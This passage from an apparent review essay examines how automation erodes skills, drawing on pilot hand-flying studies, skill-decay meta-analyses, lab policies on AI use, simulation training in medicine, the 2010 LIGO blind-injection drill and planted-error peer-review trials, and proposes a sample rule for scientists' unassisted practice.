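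The circular also advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The FAA wants the captain to decide case by case, based on the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes per flight would need 120 flights a month to reach ten hours, so meeting that quota would require drastic changes to airline flying. Hours are also a crude measure, since a pilot could meet the quota by following the flight director's cues.

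Neither the US nor Europe has made hand-flying on ordinary flights compulsory since then. In June 2025 the European regulator, EASA, revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). The bulletin remains a recommendation, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. EASA is also more cautious than the FAA. It notes that the FAA's circular suggests extensive hand-flying in normal operations, but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers aboard. In the US, section 121.423 has not changed since June 2024, and the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal on manual flying between early July and mid-September 2026.

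### What airlines did with the advice

In January 2016 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*. The audit found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. The auditors visited nine airlines picked at random from 81, and only two had analysed their own data on autopilot use.

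Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The auditors remarked that this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's own recommendation, so an airline could follow the official advice and still give its pilots almost no practice. (Nine airlines is a small sample. The share of all airlines that discouraged hand-flying could have been anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.)

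Training did not clearly make up the difference. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying. One pilot authorised by the FAA to examine others told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during a check, to reduce the risk of a graded mistake. The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule, but the auditors replied that it had not explained how it knew the rule would provide enough practice, and they listed the matter as unresolved. The audit describes training before the new manoeuvres became compulsory, since the airlines had three more years to comply.

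Fear of discipline can discourage pilots from flying by hand. Airlines record flight data and flag any flights that stray outside normal limits, which is more likely when a pilot flies by hand. In IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey of 5,650 pilots by the airlines' trade association, some described employers that treated deviations so strictly that pilots avoided hand-flying for fear of discipline. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports the same fear in a survey of training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines. Thirty per cent of those respondents said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. One commented that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they presumably need it more.

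Monitoring meant to catch poor flying discourages pilots from practising by hand, which would improve their flying. RASG-PA suggests that airlines tolerate more variation in how pilots fly when they are practising, and IATA asks airlines to use the monitoring data without punishing anyone.

Changes in air traffic also give pilots fewer opportunities to fly by hand. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-based procedures that rely on cockpit automation. Airlines require the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

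### What sixteen experienced pilots could still do

In 2014 Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues reported a test of the skills pilots keep after years of automated flying. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, each spent about five hours in a simulator. They flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but was told not to offer advice or point out problems.

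The first part tested the hand-eye skills of scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The flight management computer still supplied the route. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to go off the scale of the course indicator.

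Only two of the sixteen pilots said they practised flying on raw data, yet the group made errors in 34 of 336 raw-data assignments, about 10%. Nearly half of those errors came in the missed approach, the busiest phase, where the pilots missed 12 of the 32 speed assignments. (The study's table lists those 12 errors under raw data, but a sentence in the text attributes the higher rate to flying with the flight director on.) Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty but their hand-eye skills as largely intact.

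The pilots did worse at navigation, when they had to use ground radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All sixteen had trained on these beacons early in their careers, and none had practised with them recently. They could still operate the equipment, and all but one tuned the right beacon. But four pilots then failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, three went below the minimum permitted altitude, and six did not fly the published heading on the way out. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

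The overall error rate in the navigation test was lower than that last result may suggest. The sixteen pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities, or 17%, compared with 10% for hand-flying on raw data. The size of the mistakes differed more. Missed altitudes were off by about 4,700 feet on average in the navigation test, compared with about 730 feet in the raw-data arrivals. Pilots had lost track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the computer normally works out for them.

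In the third part, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the sixteen pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault | Followed the faulty reading into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 (wrong altitude) |
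| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 (wrong heading) |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 (stall warning) |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults. In the first two cases, another cockpit instrument gave the correct reading, but about a third of the pilots didn't visibly check it. All five who didn't check the second altimeter drifted off their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the true speed. When the control column first shook to warn of a stall, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots got at most two of these warnings, and the rest got between four and thirteen.

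Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. They relied on the pilots' memories of their training to infer that skills had decayed, so some of the weak navigators may never have been much better. The study also tested only sixteen volunteers on one type of aircraft, so its conclusions may not apply to all airline pilots.

### Thinking skills fade first

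A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison that Casner's lacks. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them flying, and tested them again four months later. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps were done, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. The researchers concluded that pilots need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but must practise these cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them.

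The two studies support each other. Mengelkoch's pilots did not fly for four months, while Casner's flew for a living but left much of the thinking to a computer, yet both groups were weakest at the same kind of task. Diagnosing a fault is one of the skills that fade early, which is a problem for any profession that relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes.

Hand-eye skills fade over time, though. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' handling of the aircraft depended more on how much they had flown in recent weeks than on their total experience. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports a similar result from a larger group, 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach on raw data in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew it less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than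 total hours or time since flight school. Airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, and the two groups flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

A study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010, found even worse results. According to the Office of Inspector General, the pilots flew with only basic instruments, and examiners scored them on a five-point scale on which 4 met the FAA's standard. Their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped circuits that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The scores fit the pattern in the other studies fairly well, since pilots fly take-offs by hand on every trip, while a holding pattern requires a good deal of mental work on timing, headings and wind. The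 gap between the pilots' reports and their scores also suggests that self-reports are a poor way to tell whether people have kept a skill.

Pilots who have lost flying skill seem to regain it quickly. According to a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes, quoted by RASG-PA, pilots returning after a break can regain up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice. But Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-eye skills assumes solid initial training, and might not hold for pilots who learn to fly with less emphasis on manual control. The pilots they tested had all practised raw-data flying extensively before automation took it over.

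### Watching the automation and rehearsing failures

Pilots are supposed to stay mentally involved while the automation flies. When the computer calculates a new point to start descending, the crew should roughly calculate it themselves, and when the aircraft turns onto a new course, they should check the chart. In principle, this gives them daily practice at the thinking part of the job.

About every two minutes, Casner's team asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only sixteen pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind wandering correlated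 more strongly with stall warnings during the airspeed fault, at 0.76.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the ability to navigate. The data also fit other explanations. For example, easily distracted pilots might make more mistakes in any test without having lost any skill. But supervising a flight management computer was a large part of these pilots' job, so they should have navigated better if watching the automation reliably preserved skill.

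The researchers recommend trying more active monitoring, which might work better, but they doubt whether people can do it, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge raised a similar objection about industrial plants thirty years earlier. Airlines had done little about it by the 2016 audit, when only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the Office of Inspector General that they did not know how to assess monitoring, apart from listening for the announcements pilots make to each other.

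The other obvious remedy is to rehearse failures, but here too the results are discouraging. Seven of Casner's sixteen pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. A comparison this small would reveal only a very large benefit, so it is weak evidence on its own. In an earlier NASA study, from 2013, pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form that airlines use in training and in less predictable forms. The study found that the responses they had practised might not carry over to real flights.

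The likely reason is that pilots know what is coming. A pilot who expects an engine failure on take-off can prepare the response and doesn't have to work out what has gone wrong. The FAA concedes in its 2022 circular that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not measure their skill in anything else. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach that begins 20 miles out, with no flight director, no automatic thrust and no guidance from air traffic control. The weakness of the American system is that it requires only set manoeuvres, which pilots can prepare for, and leaves the more varied practice optional.

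### Whether hand-flying prevents accidents

None of these studies and reviews shows that airlines or pilots who fly by hand more have fewer accidents. The studies of pilots measure how they perform in simulators. The FAA said it expected the compulsory manoeuvres to help reduce accidents, but this was a forecast made when it introduced them.

Accident investigations show that poor manual flying can contribute to a crash. In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit the ground short of the runway at San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the speed fall too low and failed to break off the landing properly. According to RASG-PA, they also listed a lack of proficiency in manual flying as a contributing factor. RASG-PA accepts that one extreme event may not reveal a wider correlation.

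Counts of errors across many accidents have a similar limit. In its 2021 safety report, IATA identified manual handling errors in half of the events it analysed in which crews lost control in flight, and failures to follow standard procedures just as often. The percentages it gives for various factors (50, 43, 36 and 21) are consistent with a sample of only 14 events. A handling error in an accident also doesn't establish that the pilot lacked practice, since well-practised pilots make mistakes too when an aircraft is out of control.

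The longer-term safety trend favours automation. According to Airbus figures reproduced by RASG-PA, each newer generation of airliners has had a lower rate of fatal accidents. Newer aircraft are better in many other ways, so automation doesn't explain all of the decline, but any harm it has done to pilots' skills has not outweighed the improvements. Flying by hand with passengers aboard also carries some risk, so EASA asks airlines to track how far pilots deviate from normal precision when they do it.

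Accidents are so rare that it would be almost impossible to test directly whether regular hand-flying prevents them. Suppose that loss of control causes one crash in every ten million flights, and that regular hand-flying would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need around 450 million flights by pilots who practised and as many by pilots who did not. Each group would require more than a decade of the world's airline traffic. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulator results. None of the studies above measured how many hours of hand-flying are enough.

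## Required unassisted practice for working scientists

Advice to scientists on keeping their skills is much vaguer than the FAA's list of compulsory manoeuvres. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, tells social scientists to "run regressions by hand sometimes" and to write the occasional section without AI. The advice rests on the view that checking work takes the same expertise as doing it. Zhang does not oppose the tools, and has built an AI system that covers the whole research process from idea to submission.

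Busy researchers who are told to practise without AI "sometimes" will probably never get round to it. A workable rule would have to specify which skills to practise, how often, how hard the tasks should be, which tools to remove and who reviews the result. Nobody has yet shown that such a rule works for scientists. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

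### A sample rule

The table sketches a rule for three kinds of work. (An assay is a laboratory test of how much of a substance a sample contains, or how active it is.)

| | Deriving a result | Analysing raw data | Running an assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Derive the main formula of a current project and check it in two simple limits | Go from the instrument's files to the main estimate and its uncertainty | Measure a protein in a sample, from making the dilutions to calculating the concentration |
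| How often | Every two to three months | Every two to three months | Every three to four months, unless a project already requires it |
| Difficulty | About a day's work, with no answer to look up | An unfamiliar data set with its real faults left in | A concentration outside the usual range |
| Tools removed | AI assistants, algebra software | AI assistants, code completion | AI planning, pipetting robot, automatic analysis |
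| Tools allowed | Textbooks and papers | Statistics packages and their manuals | Plate reader and written protocol |
| Reviewer | A colleague who has derived it separately | A colleague who has analysed the same data | The person who prepared the sample |

Each session covers a whole task because rehearsing fragments may not be enough. A review by the US research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which people learned to track a moving target. For those with up to five days of training, rehearsing the whole task worked better than rehearsing parts of it. After ten days of training, rehearsal made no difference, which suggests that thoroughly trained people need less rehearsal.

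*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, with the unassisted tasks getting progressively harder. It also stresses feedback, which should come from someone else because professionals may not notice or may play down how far their skills have declined (*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, 2026). A laboratory also cannot replace individual sessions with a group exercise. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice did a lot to maintain a team's performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals.

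### Which skills to keep

Scientists have too many skills to practise them all. A sensible rule is to keep practising a skill if it decays quickly, is slow to relearn and is needed to catch serious errors.

In *AI Dry July* (2026), a data scientist describes trying to show trainees how to reshape a table and struggling to remember the functions, despite having done the job hundreds of times. That skill decays quickly but fails the other two tests, because the manual would bring it back in minutes and forgetting a function's name rarely causes anyone to accept a false result. Schwartz's knowledge of what his central formula should contain is a much better candidate for required practice. It exposed an error that would have ruined the paper, and a physicist needs years to acquire it. Nobody has measured how quickly it would fade, although the studies of pilots suggest that thinking skills fade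 before manual ones.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a researcher, Swift, who practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In this and similar early studies, people came back below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. Fast relearning is no help in an emergency, however, and Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

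Scientists don't need extra practice in skills they still use in their ordinary work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, so practice in these may decline first, though the messages don't show how much the scientists still read and write themselves. AI has helped less with experiments, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For now, most biologists who run assays probably get enough practice from their projects.

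### How often to practise

A simple model shows how the interval between sessions depends on the rate of decay. It is an illustration, and real skills need not follow it. Suppose that skill falls as

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−λt)

where S₀ is the level just after practice, t is the number of months without practice and λ is the rate of decay. If skill must stay above a minimum m, the longest gap between sessions is

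T = ln(S₀/m)/λ

With S₀ = 0.9, m = 0.7 and λ = 0.05 a month, T is about five months, or roughly 105 working days. If two days of practice restore the skill to 0.9, practice takes about 2% of working time.

That 2% covers only one skill. Five skills would take 10%, or one day every two weeks, so the list has to be short or a group has to divide it among its members. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would accept such a division, because they want the scientific community as a whole to retain its skills and don't expect every member to have all of them. The result also depends heavily on m, which nobody knows. Raising the minimum from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the gap to 2.4 months and doubles the time required.

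*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, provides better data on λ. It estimates how long people take to lose half of what they gained in training. The next table converts those times into decay rates (λ = ln 2 divided by the time) and applies them to the example, with the same two-day sessions.

| Basis | Months to lose half the gain | λ per month | Longest gap in months | Working time per skill |
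|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 13.9 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 1.9% |
| Speed | 13 | 0.053 | 4.7 | 2.0% |
| Mixed measures | 11 | 0.063 | 4.0 | 2.4% |
| Accuracy | 6.5 | 0.107 | 2.4 | 4.0% |

Accuracy matters most for catching errors, and it needs practice about twice as often as the illustration suggests. The conversion is rough because it treats S as the share of the possible training gain that a person retains, and because it assumes exponential decay, whereas the meta-analysis fitted a steady monthly loss. Assuming a steady loss would put the gap between practice sessions for accuracy nearer three months.

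The meta-analysis also covers only skills involving movement, so it applies better to running an assay than to working through a derivation. Older reviews that Tatel discusses found that people retain movement skills better than factual knowledge, which suggests that a theorist might need more frequent practice. But years of experience probably slow the decline, and most experiments test people who have only recently learned a task.

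The best-known earlier estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel, they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.4 SD after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss takes an average trained person to about the 8th percentile of the newly trained. But the 1.4 SD figure is based on only about four data points, the 2% that involved gaps of more than a year. Half of all the data points involved gaps of a week or less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, found an average loss of 0.38 SD and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. A laboratory should therefore treat any interval from the formula as a first guess and adjust it if people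 come back rusty.

A computer simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) implies that preserving competence would take much more practice time than the sample rule requires. Its 100 simulated workers delegate heavily to a capable AI, and their own capability settles at about 0.16. One AI-free day a week raises that to 0.31, and two days raise it to 0.53. Going from 30% to 40% practice adds slightly less capability than going from 20% to 30%, although the paper describes the returns as increasing with each extra 10%. The simulation requires more time partly because it applies practice to a fixed share of all tasks, while the sample rule covers a few chosen skills. No observations of scientists support either figure.

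### What laboratories and scientists do now

Several laboratories have written rules on AI, and a common rule is that people should make the first attempt themselves. Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires members of one research group to write every first draft without AI, including Slack messages, though the head of the group expects them to use AI agents for coding. The head often notices a neglected detail only when writing out the mathematics. If a student writes out the mathematics and then finds that the AI-written code does something different, the group has caught a bug or a misunderstanding.

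Schuck's *Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tells members of a neuroscience laboratory in Hamburg to put ideas into their own words or code before turning to AI. GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* describes a stricter rule at an AI policy organisation, where staff may not use AI as the first step in reasoning or analysis. Staff also watch for people becoming worse at defending their written work aloud while the work itself stays good.

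First-attempt rules, which require scientists to try a problem themselves before using AI, need no separate practice days and let people practise on problems that matter to them. But the rules don't maintain the skills behind work that a group hands over to AI entirely, such as much of the coding at Columbia.

Some groups avoid AI for certain tasks. A University at Buffalo laboratory says in its *genai policy* (2026) that it doesn't use generative AI for writing, brainstorming or developing methods, and members of the ACORN Lab at the University of Connecticut write all their papers, conference abstracts and grant applications themselves. Scientists can also take a temporary break from AI. After forgetting table functions, one data scientist planned to spend July 2026 without AI for reading, writing and most coding.

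In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, the head of a laboratory describes a policy under which members do core intellectual tasks by hand, but trainees can delegate to AI the tasks they already do well. This makes sense while people are learning, but it is backwards for preserving skills, because people can only lose skills they already have.

*Lab AI Policy* (Gureckis, 2026) relies mainly on verification and requires no regular unassisted practice. Lab members must test AI-written statistical code on simulated data with known properties before they use it on real data. This can catch errors that even a careful reader of the code would miss. However, someone has to decide what to simulate, and a person who has never worked through raw data may leave out the flaw in the data that breaks the code.

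Scientists disagree about whether they need to protect their skills. 陈 and 崔 (2026) collected researchers' views for *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, a feature in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily. Ye Tao, an engineer who combines data from cameras and motion sensors, worries about people who ask AI for a fix when the two sensors' clocks are out of sync, without asking where the error came from or whether one millisecond matters as much as three. Ye is happy to have AI do a first screening of the literature and help with code, but not decide what an experiment can prove or why a result is credible. Chen Xiaole, who studies natural peptides (short chains of amino acids), sees no decline in skill. Identifying a peptide used to mean interpreting its fragments one by one, often with more than a hundred candidate sequences to consider, and Chen values AI tools that show early which candidates are worth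 the effort.

Ye's approach keeps judgement in human hands, but judgement may weaken if people stop doing the work that informs it. Deciding case by case what to delegate is also hard. Schuck suggests that anyone unsure whether a task involves real thinking should do it themselves. A columnist in The Transmitter doubts that people can tell useful struggle from useless struggle at the time. In one experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles much better when different painters' works were mixed together, yet 78% thought that studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better. This is a good argument for practising on a fixed schedule, regardless of how useful the practice feels.

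### Where the comparison with flying breaks down

Wang (2026), in *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, compares scientists who use AI to pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that rules in aviation and nuclear power already require recent practice. But a pilot's manual task is much better defined than a scientist's. An approach has an assigned speed and altitude, so Casner's team could count every deviation. Of the three tasks in the sample rule, only the assay is easy to score this way, because whoever prepared the test sample knows its concentration. Two competent analysts can reach different estimates from the same data, and a reviewer then has to judge their reasons. Counting hours of practice would avoid that difficulty, but the FAA advises against hour quotas even for pilots.

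Scientists can't switch off AI as easily as pilots can switch off an autopilot. The data scientist planning an AI-free July noticed that web searches now return AI summaries even when users don't want them. Ordinary software also automates a lot of reasoning, and few people would want a biologist to calculate a regression by hand. A rule requiring unassisted practice therefore has to specify which tools it excludes, based on the skill being practised. For example, algebra software defeats the purpose of practising a derivation but does little harm in a session on raw data.

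Perhaps the most important difference between pilots and scientists is time. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a scientist who finds a flaw can usually spend days or weeks relearning the method. This weakens the case for practising every technique. But scientists have no equivalent of a stall warning when a result is wrong, and if they miss the error, they won't know they need to relearn anything. Practice time is therefore better spent on judging whether an estimate is believable than on polishing the final plot.

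Enforcement is also difficult because, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, no one can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI. They would limit rules about how people work to courses, examinations and supervised training. Elsewhere, they would check whether researchers can answer for their work without AI. The Columbia group uses a modest version of this check, requiring members to be able to answer a colleague's first reasonable follow-up question without consulting their AI assistant.

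This objection is strongest against first-attempt rules, which people follow or break in private. A practice session can take place in a shared room on a set date, with a colleague present. Most laboratories can supervise two days of practice every few months, though this also takes up the colleague's time.

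## Simulated cases and planted errors as training

Scientists who practise without AI may go for months without seeing the kind of mistake an AI tool makes. A teacher can ensure they see one by inventing a case around it or planting an error in otherwise correct work. Medical schools and hospitals have trained people on invented cases for decades, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Training doctors until they pass

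McGaghie, Wayne and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning*, describe a course that taught 58 first-year residents (doctors in specialist training) in Chicago to do lumbar punctures, which draw spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. Each resident first did the procedure on a mannequin while an examiner scored it against a 21-item checklist. Only one reached the pass mark, which a panel of experts had set beforehand. The residents then had three hours of teaching and practice, with coaches correcting their mistakes. On the second test 55 passed, and the other three passed after less than an hour of extra practice.

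Teachers call this method mastery learning. Everyone has to reach the same standard, and slower students get more time. An ordinary course lasts a fixed time, so its students finish with different levels of skill. Some mastery programmes test people again months later and retrain those who no longer meet the standard.

The researchers gave the same test to 36 neurology residents, who had learned the procedure on real patients and done it many times. Two passed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the course had prepared the other group for that checklist. But nearly half of the neurology residents couldn't give the correct place to insert the needle, which is hard to blame on the test, and years of experience had evidently not corrected such mistakes.

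Most of these courses teach manual procedures, but a few teach skills closer to diagnosis. In one, 16 neurology residents practised recognising and treating prolonged seizures, where the choice and timing of drugs matter. Their median score rose from 44% to 94%, and their score in an unannounced test on the ward up to eight months later was not significantly different from that higher score.

### How good the medical evidence is

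A meta-analysis by Cook and colleagues, *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011), pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees. Compared with no training, simulation improved trainees' technique in tests by 1.09 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average trainee to about the 86th percentile of the untrained. The benefit to patients was smaller, at 0.50 SD (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.66).

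Two-thirds of those studies tested a single group before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice. It is also easy for training to produce better results than no training. *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning”* (Walsh, 2014) makes a similar point about a trial in spinal anaesthesia. One group received the standard course and the other received the same course plus extra practice, so the second group would be expected to do better.

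In *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (2011), McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues applied a stricter test by looking for studies that compared simulation with ordinary clinical training. All 14 studies they found, with 633 learners in total, favoured simulation that included focused, repeated practice with feedback. The pooled effect was a correlation of 0.71, equivalent to about 2 SD, which is very large for education research. Its size is open to doubt because only 129 of the learners were in randomized trials, four of the studies compared trainees only with their own earlier scores, and half of the studies had one of the review's authors as first author. The review covers mainly practical procedures and leaves open whether the method works for judgement or decision-making.

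Infection rates can show whether simulator training benefits real patients. Doctors often thread a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and poor technique can let bacteria into the blood. In *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2009), Barsuk and colleagues trained 92 residents on a simulator and followed infections in one intensive care unit. The rate fell from 3.2 to 0.5 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. According to Muder's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*, the hospital had introduced a package of preventive measures in August 2005, but Barsuk and colleagues found a reduction beyond what such measures achieve.

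This was an observational study, so something else may have changed when the trained residents arrived. The finding is more believable because *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) reports that infections fell again when the researchers took the course to a community hospital. Other programmes are harder to interpret. *Sustained reduction of catheter-associated bloodstream infections by simulator-training and self-assessment* (Zingg, Cartier and colleagues, 2011) describes a programme in Geneva that combined simulator training with six other measures, including a checklist and a ready-made kit, so nobody can tell how much the training contributed.

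The training can pay for itself in hospitals. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* lists two studies that estimated annual savings of $540,000 and $700,000 from fewer infections, though both relied on comparisons with earlier periods.

Skill gained on a simulator often fades. The review in *Skill decline after CVC insertion simulation training* (Legoux, 2021) found that most studies of emergency procedures showed a decline over time. Skill seems to last longer after mastery learning. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues report that 47 of 49 residents passed a catheter test straight after training, 29 of 34 six months later, and 26 of 31 after a year. The decline was not statistically significant, but more than a third of the group had dropped out by the last test. Different residents failed each time, so a hospital can't predict who will need retraining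 and has to test everyone.

### The false gravitational wave of 2010

Research has few drills of this kind, and the most elaborate took place in physics. In 2010 nobody had directly detected gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Overstated claims had hurt the field before. Two collaborations were looking for the waves, LIGO with detectors in the United States and Virgo with one in Italy. Two LIGO physicists, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, describe the drill in *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, published in Nautilus.

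In autumn 2009 the collaborations authorised about five people to secretly add false signals to the detectors, a procedure called blind injection. The analysts knew that this team might add a few signals or none, and they had to treat whatever they found as real. The team would leave traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to open. Many senior managers did not know what the team had done.

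On 16 September 2010 the secret team nudged the detectors' mirrors to create a strong signal that rose in frequency, as physicists expected from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. Kanner, then a graduate student, was on call and got the alert at 2:40 in the morning. Nine people discussed the signal for half an hour and then asked robotic telescopes to look at the part of the sky it seemed to come from.

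The analysts worked on it for six months. To find out how often noise alone could produce such a match, they shifted one detector's data in time relative to another's, so that any remaining coincidence had to be accidental. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) puts the rate at less than once in 7,000 years. Other groups looked for instrument faults, searched the telescope images for an afterglow and estimated the masses of the two objects. An independent committee checked all the work. About 700 scientists argued over the wording of the paper, including whether to call the result a "detection" or only "evidence".

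Anyone who plants errors needs to check the answer key as carefully as the test. In March 2011, about 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another hundred online voted unanimously that their work on a signal was ready to announce. The director of the LIGO Laboratory then opened an envelope and told them the signal was fake. According to LIGO, the secret team that planted it had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error for one detector. As a result, the analysts had identified two black holes instead of the intended black hole and neutron star, and had placed them in the wrong part of the sky.

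An exercise in an earlier run went less well. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a false signal that fell in a period the main search excluded because of seismic disturbance. The organisers revealed the answers before the analysts had looked through the excluded data, so the exercise did not test how they would have followed up that signal.

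When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the physicists first asked whether it was another drill. They opened the secret channel, found nothing, and then reused the detection checklist and adapted the committee from 2010. Kanner and Weinstein credit the drill for how calm the first few days were, but they took part in both events, and nobody can know how 2015 would have gone without it. The checklist was at least a concrete benefit. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, calls the exercise extreme in the time and effort it took.

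The right answer in 2010 was to believe the signal, because it closely imitated a real one. The drill tested whether hundreds of people could recognise a discovery and agree on it. It could not show whether they would reject a bad result, which is the more pressing question with AI-generated work.

### Errors in manuscripts and weapons in luggage

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors. In a study for the BMJ, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to about 600 of the journal's reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found on average between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, and so missed about two-thirds of them.

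Training peer reviewers barely improved their work. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes a self-taught course that slightly improved reviewers' ability to find errors, but the gain disappeared within six months. Workshops were popular but made no difference, nor did sending reviewers the editor's rating of their reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of reports. However, its estimate was imprecise, and many participants had dropped out.

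The amount of practice probably explains part of why simulation worked so well for residents and so badly for reviewers. Nobody made the reviewers continue until they could find, say, seven errors out of nine. The tasks also differ. A lumbar puncture has much the same steps every time, so a doctor can learn the list, while a paper can go wrong in ways that no list covers. If this difference matters more than the amount of practice, planted errors will teach scientists less than the medical results imply. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests trying longer, more structured courses and using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers find faults.

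*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes how to make manuscripts with planted errors. With permission, the researchers put ten errors into each of five published neurology papers by breaking the reporting guidelines for that type of study.

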